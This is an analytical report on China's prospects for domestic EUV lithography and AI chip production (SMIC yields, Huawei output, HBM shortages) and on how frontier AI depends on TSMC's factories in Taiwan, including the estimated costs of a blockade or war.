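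China could also be faster than ASML was. Its engineers already know that the light source should use tin rather than xenon, they can hire people who have built the machines, and hackers have repeatedly broken into ASML's networks from China. ASML's suppliers had to be convinced that EUV would be profitable, whereas a Chinese state fund with about $48 billion names lithography as a target. Chinese chipmakers might want more than 100 EUV machines a year, several times ASML's early sales. Tsinghua University has also proposed a second technical route, generating the light with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres around, but this is still at an early stage.

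Other differences would slow China down. Zeiss and Trumpf led their fields before they worked on EUV, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university projects. SMIC has less experience than TSMC in telling whether a fault comes from the lithography machine or from another step. Export controls on etching, deposition and measuring equipment make it harder to test an EUV machine at 5 nm. Chinese producers supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings for the 248 and 193 nm machines China already uses, and have barely begun on coatings for EUV. Lacking a single input like this could hold up production even if the EUV machine worked.

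### Why other forecasters give different dates

Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. Analysts at the bank UBS concluded from patents and other signs of technical maturity that China is about where ASML was in 2004. Volunteers on the forecasting site Metaculus put probabilities on questions with written rules, including *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023).

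| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project insiders, via Reuters | December 2025 | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 (official goal) or 2030 |
| Metaculus | September 2025 | China makes EUV equipment | median June 2027 |
| Metaculus | September 2025 | A Chinese factory uses EUV in volume production | 90% before 2033 |
| Metaculus | September 2025 | Volume production uses a Chinese immersion machine | 80% before 2028 |
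| Patel, via Low and colleagues | March 2026 | Pre-commercial EUV machines | by 2030 |
| UBS, via TrendForce | September 2026 | High-volume production of immersion machines | in 2 to 5 years |
| UBS, via TrendForce | September 2026 | EUV machines | unlikely within 10 years |
| Low and colleagues | June 2026 | Commercial 5 nm production with Chinese EUV | 2037–2044 |

Many of these forecasts are compatible. Metaculus's median of 2027 is for a "fully functional" machine, and Low and colleagues point out that a single prototype might qualify. ASML's EUV machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. If China reaches that stage in 2030, as Patel predicts, commercial use could follow almost immediately or, at ASML's pace, as late as 2043. Producing working chips in 2028 would put China roughly where AMD and IBM were in 2008.

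The two forecasts for immersion DUV are also for different milestones. UBS's date is for volume production of machines, and a machine that prints 28 nm chips would count. Low and colleagues' date is for commercial production of 7 nm chips, which requires much better overlay. Both could be right if, by 2030, Aishengna is selling dozens of machines that are still not accurate enough for AI accelerators. Fouquet's figure measures how far behind China was in 2024. Converting it to a date, 2034 to 2039, requires assuming that China advances at ASML's old pace. ASML also has a commercial interest in reassuring investors that no competitor is close.

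Differences in wording do not fully explain the gap between the forecasts. Metaculus forecasters gave a 90% chance of volume production with EUV before 2033, at least four years ahead of the earliest date from Low and colleagues, and UBS considers even the machines unlikely by then. The Metaculus question's title does not require a Chinese-made machine, so imported ones could also count if the export ban ended, but few people would have thought that likely enough to explain 90%. These forecasters evidently expected China to move much faster than ASML did. Their numbers are more than a year old and predate Reuters' report. The sample may also be small, since the question about EUV equipment had only 27 forecasters in August 2025, and its median moved by five months within a few weeks.

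RAND, an American research organisation, tried to remove the ambiguity by specifying performance. Its Forecasting Initiative asked whether, before 1 January 2026, a Chinese organisation would make immersion machines that could process at least 140 wafers an hour. Nobody has published evidence of such a machine, and Aishengna's began production only later in 2026. RAND also compared forecasts from experts and from a crowd of forecasters about what China could build by 2026 and 2030. *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), ThinkTankWeekly's summary of RAND's study, reports that the experts were slightly more accurate and stressed how little time China had.

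Bargaining over AI chips depends on when Chinese machines can make them in quantity. For EUV, the late 2030s is the better-supported estimate, because Low and colleagues show how they reach it and UBS reaches a similar one from patents. UBS compares China's position to that of ASML in 2004, when ASML was about 15 years from mass production. On that timeline, China would reach mass production in 2041. It could do so in the early 2030s if several of its advantages work together.

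### Whether AI could shorten the work

ASML developed EUV without AI systems that could write software or design experiments. Low and colleagues think coding agents could already help, because an EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, and software also corrects mask patterns and analyses measurements. More capable systems might replace some physical tests with simulation, run automated laboratories and learn more from each experiment. Low and colleagues consider the size of this effect a major uncertainty and do not estimate it.

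A simple formula shows what it depends on. Suppose a project would take T years without AI, and AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast while the rest takes as long as before. The new duration is

T × (1 − f + f/s)

The product method gives T as 12 to 14 years from 2025. If AI makes a third of the work ten times as fast, the project takes 8.4 to 9.8 years and ends between 2033 and 2035. If it does the same for half the work, the project ends around 2032. Even if a third of the work took no time at all, the rest would take 8 to 9.3 years. These fractions are illustrations, but they show that the speed of the AI matters less than how much of the work it can take over.

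Much of the remaining work is physical. Engineers have to polish mirrors for months, run a source for thousands of hours to see what fails, and print wafers in a busy factory to find errors that simulations missed. AI could shorten this work too by reducing the number of attempts, but Chinese suppliers would still have to make the parts. Faster progress should appear first in immersion DUV, where Aishengna's 20 machines are due in 2027, and then in Shenzhen, if the prototype prints a working chip before 2028.

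## How many AI chips China can make without EUV

China will probably not have its own EUV machines before the 2030s. Until it does, it has to make AI chips with immersion DUV machines, most of which are imported. It already makes large numbers of AI chips this way. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI accelerators, will produce about 1.5 million in 2026, with less than 4% of the combined computing power of those Nvidia produces that year. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory currently limits Huawei's production more than a shortage of lithography machines does.

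### Multipatterning, step by step

An immersion machine can print parallel lines about 80 nm apart, center to center, in a single exposure. To get lines 40 nm apart, a foundry can print every second line, etch the pattern, apply a new light-sensitive coating and print the lines in between. The second set has to land exactly halfway between the first. An error of 4 nm makes one gap 4 nm too narrow and the next 4 nm too wide.

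Self-aligned double patterning avoids this problem by making the extra lines without a second exposure:

1. The foundry prints and etches a row of temporary ridges 80 nm apart.
2. A deposition tool covers the ridges with a thin, even film.
3. An etching tool removes the film from all flat surfaces, which leaves a thin wall on each side of every ridge.
4. A second etch removes the ridges. Two walls now stand where each ridge was, so the walls are 40 nm apart.
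5. The walls act as a mask while the foundry etches the pattern into the layer below.

Quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4, with the walls in place of the ridges, and halves the spacing again to 20 nm. Both versions produce unbroken lines, so the foundry needs further exposures to cut them wherever the circuit has a gap, and those cuts must align with the lines.

Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC and found signs of both double and quadruple patterning (*Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*). The lines in the finest wiring were 32.5 nm apart, which points to quadruple patterning. Those in the next two layers were 38 and 40 nm apart, which double patterning can produce. A comparable TSMC process spaces its finest lines about 40 nm apart and does not need quadruple patterning.

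The extra passes take time on the lithography machines and on the tools for deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement. A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of its layers need two to four passes on an immersion machine, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The institute estimates that Chinese foundries use 1.5 to 2 times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished Ascend accelerators, Huawei's AI chips, compared with about three months for similar nodes at TSMC (cited in Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). The longer cycle also slows learning, because engineers wait longer to see whether a change helped.

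Each extra step can also ruin chips. If a process needs 40 extra steps and each ruins 0.5% of the chips, together they ruin 18% (1 − 0.995^40). If a film is uneven, the walls it forms vary in thickness, so the lines vary in width. Ahmad and Wagner measured widths alternating between roughly 21.5 and 24 nm in SMIC's finest wiring.

### What more defects do to the yield

In the yield formula Y = e^(−A × D), where A is chip area and D is defect density, a higher defect density reduces yield by a larger proportion for large chips such as AI accelerators. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements of SMIC or TSMC.

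| Chip area | Defects per cm² | Chips on a 300 mm wafer | Yield | Working chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm² | 0.1 | 90 | 55% | 50 |
| 6 cm² | 0.3 | 90 | 17% | 15 |
| 4 cm² | 0.1 | 143 | 67% | 96 |
| 4 cm² | 0.3 | 143 | 30% | 43 |

With 6 cm² chips, tripling the defect density cuts the number of working chips by 70%. The foundry still has to process the whole wafer, so each working chip costs more than three times as much.

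Smaller chips recover part of the loss. At 0.3 defects per cm², a wafer of 4 cm² chips contains 172 cm² of working silicon, compared with 90 cm² for the larger ones. Huawei's 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, joined two processor chips of about 6.65 cm² each, while its 2026 Ascend 950 joins two of about 4 cm² each. Many of the 910C's processor chips reportedly came from TSMC, and the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose the smaller size to improve yield.

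SMIC does not publish its yields. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20%. For a 6 cm² chip, a 20% yield would mean about 0.27 defects per cm², close to the worse case in the table.

### SMIC's most advanced process

SMIC's best process in volume production is N+3, the third generation of its 7 nm technology. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone, and found it much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest accelerators fits about 224 million in the same area.

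SMIC's chips lag further in energy use than in density. An Apple low-power processor core does 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Part of this difference comes from Apple's designs and part from TSMC's newer processes.

Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC's next process could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre without EUV, roughly the density of TSMC's 5 nm process. At least one more wiring layer would need quadruple patterning, which would raise costs and leave less room for error. Their estimate qualifies the view of Low and colleagues that China cannot effectively go below 7 nm without EUV. SMIC can probably make denser chips, but at a cost that few foundries would accept if they had an alternative.

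### What the imported machines could produce

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below: 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Other factories may add to that capacity. Huawei is building its own, and Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its two newest processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, on government orders.

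China bought many of the machines it needs before controls tightened. Its share of ASML's immersion DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Low and colleagues, citing the report of the House Select Committee on the CCP, say that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. That number almost certainly covers only immersion machines, because China received more than 180 DUV machines of all kinds in 2024 alone. ASML shipped 374 that year, including 129 immersion machines, and the committee found that most of each type, immersion and dry, went to China.

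The American Enterprise Institute, which wants tighter export controls, calculates that the 90 or so immersion machines China bought in 2024 could process several million 7 nm wafers a year. This figure is a ceiling because the institute assumes that each machine makes 2.4 million passes a year, which would require running day and night at 275 wafers an hour.

A more cautious calculation still leaves China with spare capacity. It assumes that 180 machines run at half that rate, that all 80 lithography steps need an immersion machine, and that 12 of those steps take four passes while the rest take one. Each wafer then needs 116 passes, and the machines can finish about 155,000 wafers a month, roughly 2.5 times SMIC's estimated advanced capacity in 2026.

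China could not devote all of these machines to AI chips. Many of them make memory or older chips, some may not align layers accurately enough for 7 nm, and a factory also needs matching equipment for the other steps. But China could probably expand its output for some time without importing another lithography machine, as long as it can maintain the ones it has. The machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML, so the servicing ban proposed in Congress could reduce China's capacity.

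### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

Published figures for Huawei's 2026 AI chip output range from 600,000 to 1.6 million, partly because they count different things. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites Bloomberg's report of a plan to make about 600,000 of a single model, the Ascend 910C, roughly twice the 2025 number. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gives the plan for the whole Ascend line as up to 1.6 million dies (individual pieces of silicon), including some Huawei already had in stock. With two dies in each accelerator, that would make at most 800,000 accelerators.

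Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million is for finished accelerators, which would need about 3 million dies, so units alone don't explain the gap. The estimate is newer than Huawei's reported plan and includes 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which don't use scarce high-bandwidth memory. The Wall Street Journal has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million. The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports SemiAnalysis's estimates for earlier years.

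| Year | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | Accelerators | The Decoder |
| 2025 | 805,000 | Accelerators | The Decoder |
| 2025 | 800,000 | Accelerators | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | about 600,000 | Ascend 910C accelerators only (plan) | IEEE ComSoc |
| 2026 | up to 1.6 million | Dies, including stock (plan) | Gulf News |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Accelerators | Epoch AI |

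The figures for 2024 and 2025 are a poor measure of what SMIC can make, because much of Huawei's output in those years used dies from TSMC. Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million of them by getting around American export controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026, so 2027 will be a better test of Chinese manufacturing.

Huawei also competes with other Chinese designers for SMIC's wafers. One of them, Cambricon, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next accelerator, the Ascend 960, by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up.

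### High-bandwidth memory, the tighter limit

Analysts disagree about what most limits Chinese production. The American Enterprise Institute considers processor manufacturing the hardest step to replicate. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025, because Ascend production needs at most 20,000 wafers a month. The yield illustration supports SemiAnalysis's view. Even with 0.3 defects per cm², 20,000 wafers a month would provide enough 4 cm² dies for about 5 million two-die accelerators a year, more than three times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make. The calculation assumes SMIC would give Huawei a third of its advanced capacity, although its factories are nearly full.

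Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output shows how little of it contains Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

| Accelerator | Source of its memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

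Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before US export controls took effect around the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Its estimate of smuggled HBM is much less certain because it is inferred from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to fill the gap in the country's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In October 2026, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported that the company would begin limited production of HBM3E within two months, although only 20–30% of its chips were usable. SK hynix achieves about 70%. In tests, CXMT's product performed more like HBM3, the previous generation, and Samsung is already selling HBM4.

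Stacking makes high yields hard to reach, because one bad layer or connection can spoil the whole stack. Suppose a stack has eight layers and the manufacturer gets each one right 95% of the time. About 66% of the stacks then work (0.95^8), compared with 27% if the manufacturer gets each layer right 85% of the time. A modest improvement at each layer could therefore increase output substantially.

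CXMT's decision to start anyway reflects how scarce HBM is in China. Sources told Reuters that HBM costs several times more through unofficial channels, and Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers have raised their AI chip prices by 20–50%. CXMT is also improving its ordinary memory. It began mass-producing its fifth-generation DRAM in September, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times.

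SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028 if it used Chinese HBM alone. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output.

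By then the processor would matter more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and expects this lead to shrink to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 to 9 times, because TSMC's processes would keep improving while SMIC's remained between 7 and 5 nm. Huawei plans to make up for this by stacking processor dies, but not in its AI accelerators until 2030.

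### China's total computing power

Huawei's and Nvidia's accelerators differ too much to compare by unit count, so Epoch AI converts both into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's 1.5 million units equal 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million. At the upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range, Huawei's share rises to 6%. These figures compare peak speeds, and Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice because its software is less mature. Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips in one high-speed system. It already connects 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and plans systems of 8,192.

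What Chinese companies can use differs from what China makes, because they also import and rent foreign chips.

| Source of computing power | Estimate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips | about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 | Assumes Huawei makes 80% of the total |
| Legal imports | nearly 900,000 chips approved by Washington in six months | Beijing has kept many out |
| Smuggled chips | about 140,000 in 2024 | The range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
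| Chips rented abroad | about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms | New American licensing rules of November 2026 |

The rows cannot simply be added, because they cover different periods and the last is a share of the total. Camba takes the smuggling estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. If the 140,000 smuggled chips made up 6–10% of China's AI computing capacity and were about as powerful as the average chip there, China's total stock in 2024 was 1.4 to 2.3 million such chips.

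Camba also cites public data on supercomputers which suggest that the United States has about five times as much computing power for training AI as China. That is far less than the 25-fold gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's production, because many of the chips in Chinese data centres are Nvidia's. The data also omit systems that their owners keep secret.

Whether the fivefold gap widens depends heavily on imports. If American data centres take 11.5 million H100 equivalents in 2026, half of Nvidia's output, and China adds only its own chips, the United States will add about ten times as much as China. If China also imports 900,000 H200s, each about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, the ratio falls to just under six. This calculation leaves out rented chips, which would lower the ratio, and the accelerators that Google and Amazon design, which would raise it. Still, US export licences and Chinese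 import approvals could change China's position in a single year about as much as its domestic production does.

### What the shortage has done to Chinese models

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months, but the gap in computing power is larger. Camba cites an Epoch AI estimate that the performance of leading American systems doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a fivefold lead in computing power equals about 21 months of growth. Chinese developers are therefore either getting more out of each chip or putting a larger share of their chips into their best models.

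Better software can make up for a lot of missing hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which an Nvidia system produced nearly five times as much text per second with one program for running models as with another. A developer can also concentrate its chips on one large training run, so a country with much less computing power in total can still produce a few very capable models.

The shortage has raised costs and delayed training runs. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia chips.

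Running models for users may be the greater difficulty, because every additional customer needs computing power. The American Enterprise Institute says that Chinese developers have far too little computing power to offer their models worldwide. Huawei designed its 2026 accelerators around this problem. The 950PR has slower memory and is meant for reading a user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The 950DT is meant for writing the answer, which requires fetching the model from memory repeatedly, so it has the scarce HBM.

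Over time, the shortage could also make Huawei more competitive. Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips find faults in Huawei's software and give the company early knowledge of what new models need, much as American developers have long done for Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks this process has only just begun.

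## How much frontier AI depends on factories in Taiwan

TSMC makes almost all of the chips that frontier AI runs on, most of them in Taiwan. Its Arizona plants could supply part of American demand by the end of the decade. For now they use older processes, and most AI processors made there still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. A long interruption to production in Taiwan would stop most of the world's output of AI accelerators, though chips already in data centres would keep running.

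TSMC's lead has grown during the AI boom. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) puts its share of foundry revenue at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 66% two years earlier. Samsung had 6.4% and SMIC about 5%.

Its share of advanced chips is even higher. In the same quarter, 79% of its wafer revenue came from nodes of 7 nm and below (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). Even if Samsung and SMIC had earned all their foundry revenue from such nodes, TSMC would have had over 80% of the three companies' combined revenue from them. Intel also makes advanced chips, but mostly for its own products.

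Epoch AI's production estimates for Nvidia and the Chinese designers imply that TSMC's share of AI accelerator production is about 95% in 2026, since Nvidia relies on TSMC for nearly all its accelerators. Including Google, Amazon and AMD would raise that share, because TSMC makes their accelerators too, and including Samsung's few orders would lower it.

### Why production concentrated in Taiwan

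A chip plant costs nearly as much to own at half capacity as at full capacity. TSMC plans to spend $265 billion on 12 plants in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). That is about $22 billion per plant. If a plant processes 30,000 wafers a month for five years, construction and equipment add about $12,000 to the cost of each wafer, or about $24,000 at half that output. TSMC has more than 500 customers, so when one orders less, another can often use the capacity.

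High output also improves yield. Each wafer gives engineers more data on which step causes defects, so the company that makes the most wafers can usually find and fix faults sooner. It then gets more working chips per wafer, which helps it win the next large order. A new competitor has to pay for a full-sized plant before it has the orders or the experience.

Customers also trust TSMC because it does not compete with them. Morris Chang founded the company in 1987 to make other firms' designs and sell none of its own. Nvidia can give TSMC the plans for its next accelerator without revealing them to a rival. Samsung and Intel also make chips for other firms, but both sell their own processors.

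The Taiwanese government provided about half of TSMC's starting capital. Suppliers of chemicals, parts and repairs settled around the science parks in Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan. When a new process goes wrong, engineers from another plant can arrive within hours. A plant outside Taiwan has to bring in many of these engineers and suppliers or do without them.

TSMC now keeps 58.7% of its revenue as operating profit. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that people in the supply chain thought TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly in its October earnings call. Customers have good reason to want a second supplier, but few can wait for one to catch up.

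### What has moved abroad

TSMC chose Arizona in 2020 for its first advanced American plant, which began volume production in late 2024. The plant's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. By July 2026 it was contributing to profits, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). These results show that TSMC can reproduce its methods in the United States, which many doubted. Money and time remain obstacles, and overseas plants still lower the company's profit margin, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

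The schedule below combines Chen's dates for installing equipment with the production targets in GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

| Arizona plant | Process | Status in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Equipment due from the fourth quarter of 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and A16, its successor | Equipment due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
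| Fourth | Not given | Early construction | Not given |
| Fifth | Not given | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | Not given |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | Reportedly by 2028 |

At the groundbreaking for the fifth plant, President Trump said TSMC's total investment was $365 billion. The company then said it was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

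A chip plant can take years to reach useful output after its building is finished. TSMC completed the shell of its second Arizona plant in 2025, about two years before the target for volume production. Qualifying the lines and increasing output can take up to a year after the equipment is installed, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025). TSMC had planned to start production at the plant in 2028 but made the date somewhat earlier at the urging of American customers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

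TSMC will start making 3 nm chips in Arizona almost five years after it did in Taiwan. Taiwan's government wants TSMC to keep its newest processes in Taiwan, where the company also does its research.

Arizona's output is also small compared with the rest of TSMC's. In 2025, TSMC could process the equivalent of more than 17 million 300 mm wafers. A plant making 30,000 a month would add about 2%, though its share of advanced wafers would be larger. In April 2025, when TSMC planned to spend $165 billion in Arizona, its chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors that the state would eventually have about 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nm and below. The extra $100 billion may raise that share, but many of the plants will open after 2030.

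Other companies offer some alternatives. Samsung makes advanced chips in South Korea and is building a plant in Taylor, Texas, where it plans to make AI chips for Tesla. Counterpoint Research considers better yields on Samsung's 2 nm process the key to winning more advanced orders. Intel makes its own processors in Arizona on a comparable process but has had trouble attracting large outside customers. Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy state support, aims to start mass production at 2 nm in Hokkaido in 2027, with no earlier generation of its own to learn from. Each process has its own design rules, so a customer moving an existing design to one of these firms would have to rework and recheck the layout, which can take a year or more.

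### Which steps still take chips back to Taiwan

A wafer of AI processors finished in Phoenix normally flies to Taiwan, where TSMC joins the processors to high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. The packaged accelerators then go to server factories in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States or elsewhere. A blockade of Taiwan could therefore hold up even accelerators whose processors were made in the United States. Phone processors depend less on packaging in Taiwan because they can use simpler packaging available in other countries.

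TSMC and Amkor, an American packaging company, are both building advanced packaging plants in Arizona. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) gives 2028 as the reported opening date for TSMC's, but TSMC has not said which chips it will package there. Meanwhile, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes the company turning sugarcane fields in Taibao into one of the world's largest packaging bases. Arizona could therefore complete some accelerators by 2028 without Taiwan's packaging plants, while most of the world's supply still passed through them.

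### What a blockade or war would cost

Several studies have estimated the economic damage from losing Taiwan's chips. Their totals are not directly comparable because the studies measure different things and make different assumptions.

In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, and Boston Consulting Group estimated that if all of Taiwan's foundries stopped for a year, electronics makers would lose about $490 billion in revenue. If the foundries were lost permanently, they estimated, replacing the capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. The $350 billion estimate now looks low, since TSMC plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona without replacing its Taiwanese plants.

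Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a blockade that stopped Taiwan from trading would put more than $2 trillion of business at risk, including up to $1.6 trillion a year in revenue for companies that need Taiwanese chips. The estimate did not include the effects of sanctions or any military response.

In a 2023 working paper, economists at the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency, simulated a severe disruption of Taiwanese chipmaking. They estimated that American manufacturers could pay up to 59% more for logic chips, the kind that process data. Their trade model assumes that buyers can switch to other suppliers as prices rise, and it covers a broad category of chips, many of which other countries also make.

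In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics modelled a blockade of Taiwan and a war over it, counting the effects of lost chips, broken trade links and financial market turmoil. In the blockade scenario, Taiwan loses its trade with the rest of the world, but the United States and China do not fight. In the war scenario, the United States joins in, and trade between the two camps collapses.

| Study | Scenario | Estimated loss |
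|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group | Taiwan's foundries stop for a year | $490 billion in electronics revenue |
| Rhodium Group | Blockade, without sanctions or military response | More than $2 trillion in business at risk |
| International Trade Commission economists | Severe disruption of chipmaking | Up to 59% higher US prices for logic chips |
| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade | 5% of world output in the first year: Taiwan 12.2%, China 8.9%, US 3.3% |
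| Bloomberg Economics | War | About 10% of world output, or $10 trillion: Taiwan 40%, China 16.7%, US 6.7% |

All four studies predate most of the AI boom, and TSMC's annual revenue has more than doubled since 2022. None gives a separate estimate for frontier AI, where substitutes are much scarcer than for ordinary logic chips. With an elasticity of 3, the formula for a buyer that loses some of its suppliers implies that losing 95% of supply multiplies the buyer's cost by about 4.5. The cost of accelerators would rise even more in the first year, because other foundries could not quickly make the same designs.

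The damage to AI would build up over time. If developers had expected their computing power to double within a year, a twelve-month halt in chip supply would leave them with half of what they had planned. They could still improve their software and use their existing chips, but they would have to choose between larger training runs and serving more customers. A blockade would leave the factories intact, but a war might destroy them, and replacing them would take years.

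### Gas and helium through the Strait of Hormuz

A blockade could stop the factories without damaging them, by cutting off fuel and materials. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and generates about half its electricity from natural gas, which arrives by ship. It stores only about 11 days' supply of gas. TSMC alone uses close to a tenth of the island's electricity. Chipmakers also need helium, mainly to cool wafers during processing and to check vacuum equipment for leaks.

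The disruption in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 put part of this supply at risk. Qatar normally provides about a third of Taiwan's liquefied gas and about a third of the world's helium, and its tankers must pass through the strait. TSMC's results show no sign of lost production. In the second quarter its wafer shipments grew, according to TrendForce, and its plants ran closer to full capacity than in the first. Revenue rose again in the third quarter. These results rule out a long shutdown, although TSMC could still have come close to one.

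This was a much milder test than a blockade of Taiwan would be. A buyer that loses Qatari gas can bid for cargoes from Australia or the United States as long as ships can reach its ports. In a February 2026 trade agreement, Taiwan planned to buy $44.4 billion of American liquefied gas and crude oil from 2025 to 2029, according to the US trade representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. American gas avoids Hormuz but could not reach Taiwan if China closed the sea around it. Larger fuel stores would help in both cases.

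### Whether the factories deter an attack

In his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*, the journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea that chips protect Taiwan. The argument is that China needs Taiwanese chips, so an attack would damage Chinese industry, and that the United States needs them too, so it has a strong reason to defend the island. Christensen observes that Beijing has largely spared Taiwanese electronics from its sanctions, which fits the claim about China, at least for pressure short of an attack.

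American export controls have weakened that half. TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020, and since late 2024 it has also refused most Chinese orders for advanced AI chips. Chinese factories still buy large numbers of less advanced Taiwanese chips, so a war would hurt them, but Chinese AI developers have less to lose than they once did. They might even gain on American companies, which would lose almost all their new accelerators if TSMC stopped production, while SMIC could keep making chips until it ran short of foreign parts and materials.

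The loss of chips may also matter little to a government that has already decided to fight. Beijing's claim that Taiwan is part of China long predates the chip industry. In Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, China loses about a sixth of its output, through lost trade and finance as well as chips. A leadership willing to accept that loss for political reasons would probably not be deterred by the loss of chips alone.

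China could not expect to capture Taiwan's chip factories in working order, because they depend on Dutch and American service engineers, Japanese chemicals and constant contact with customers. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the plants inoperable. The factories are therefore a poor reason to invade, but the prospect of losing them would deter Beijing only if it wanted them. *Broken Nest* (2021), by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants itself if China invaded. The threat would be hard to believe, since carrying it out would ruin what was left of Taiwan's economy, and it would not deter a blockade.

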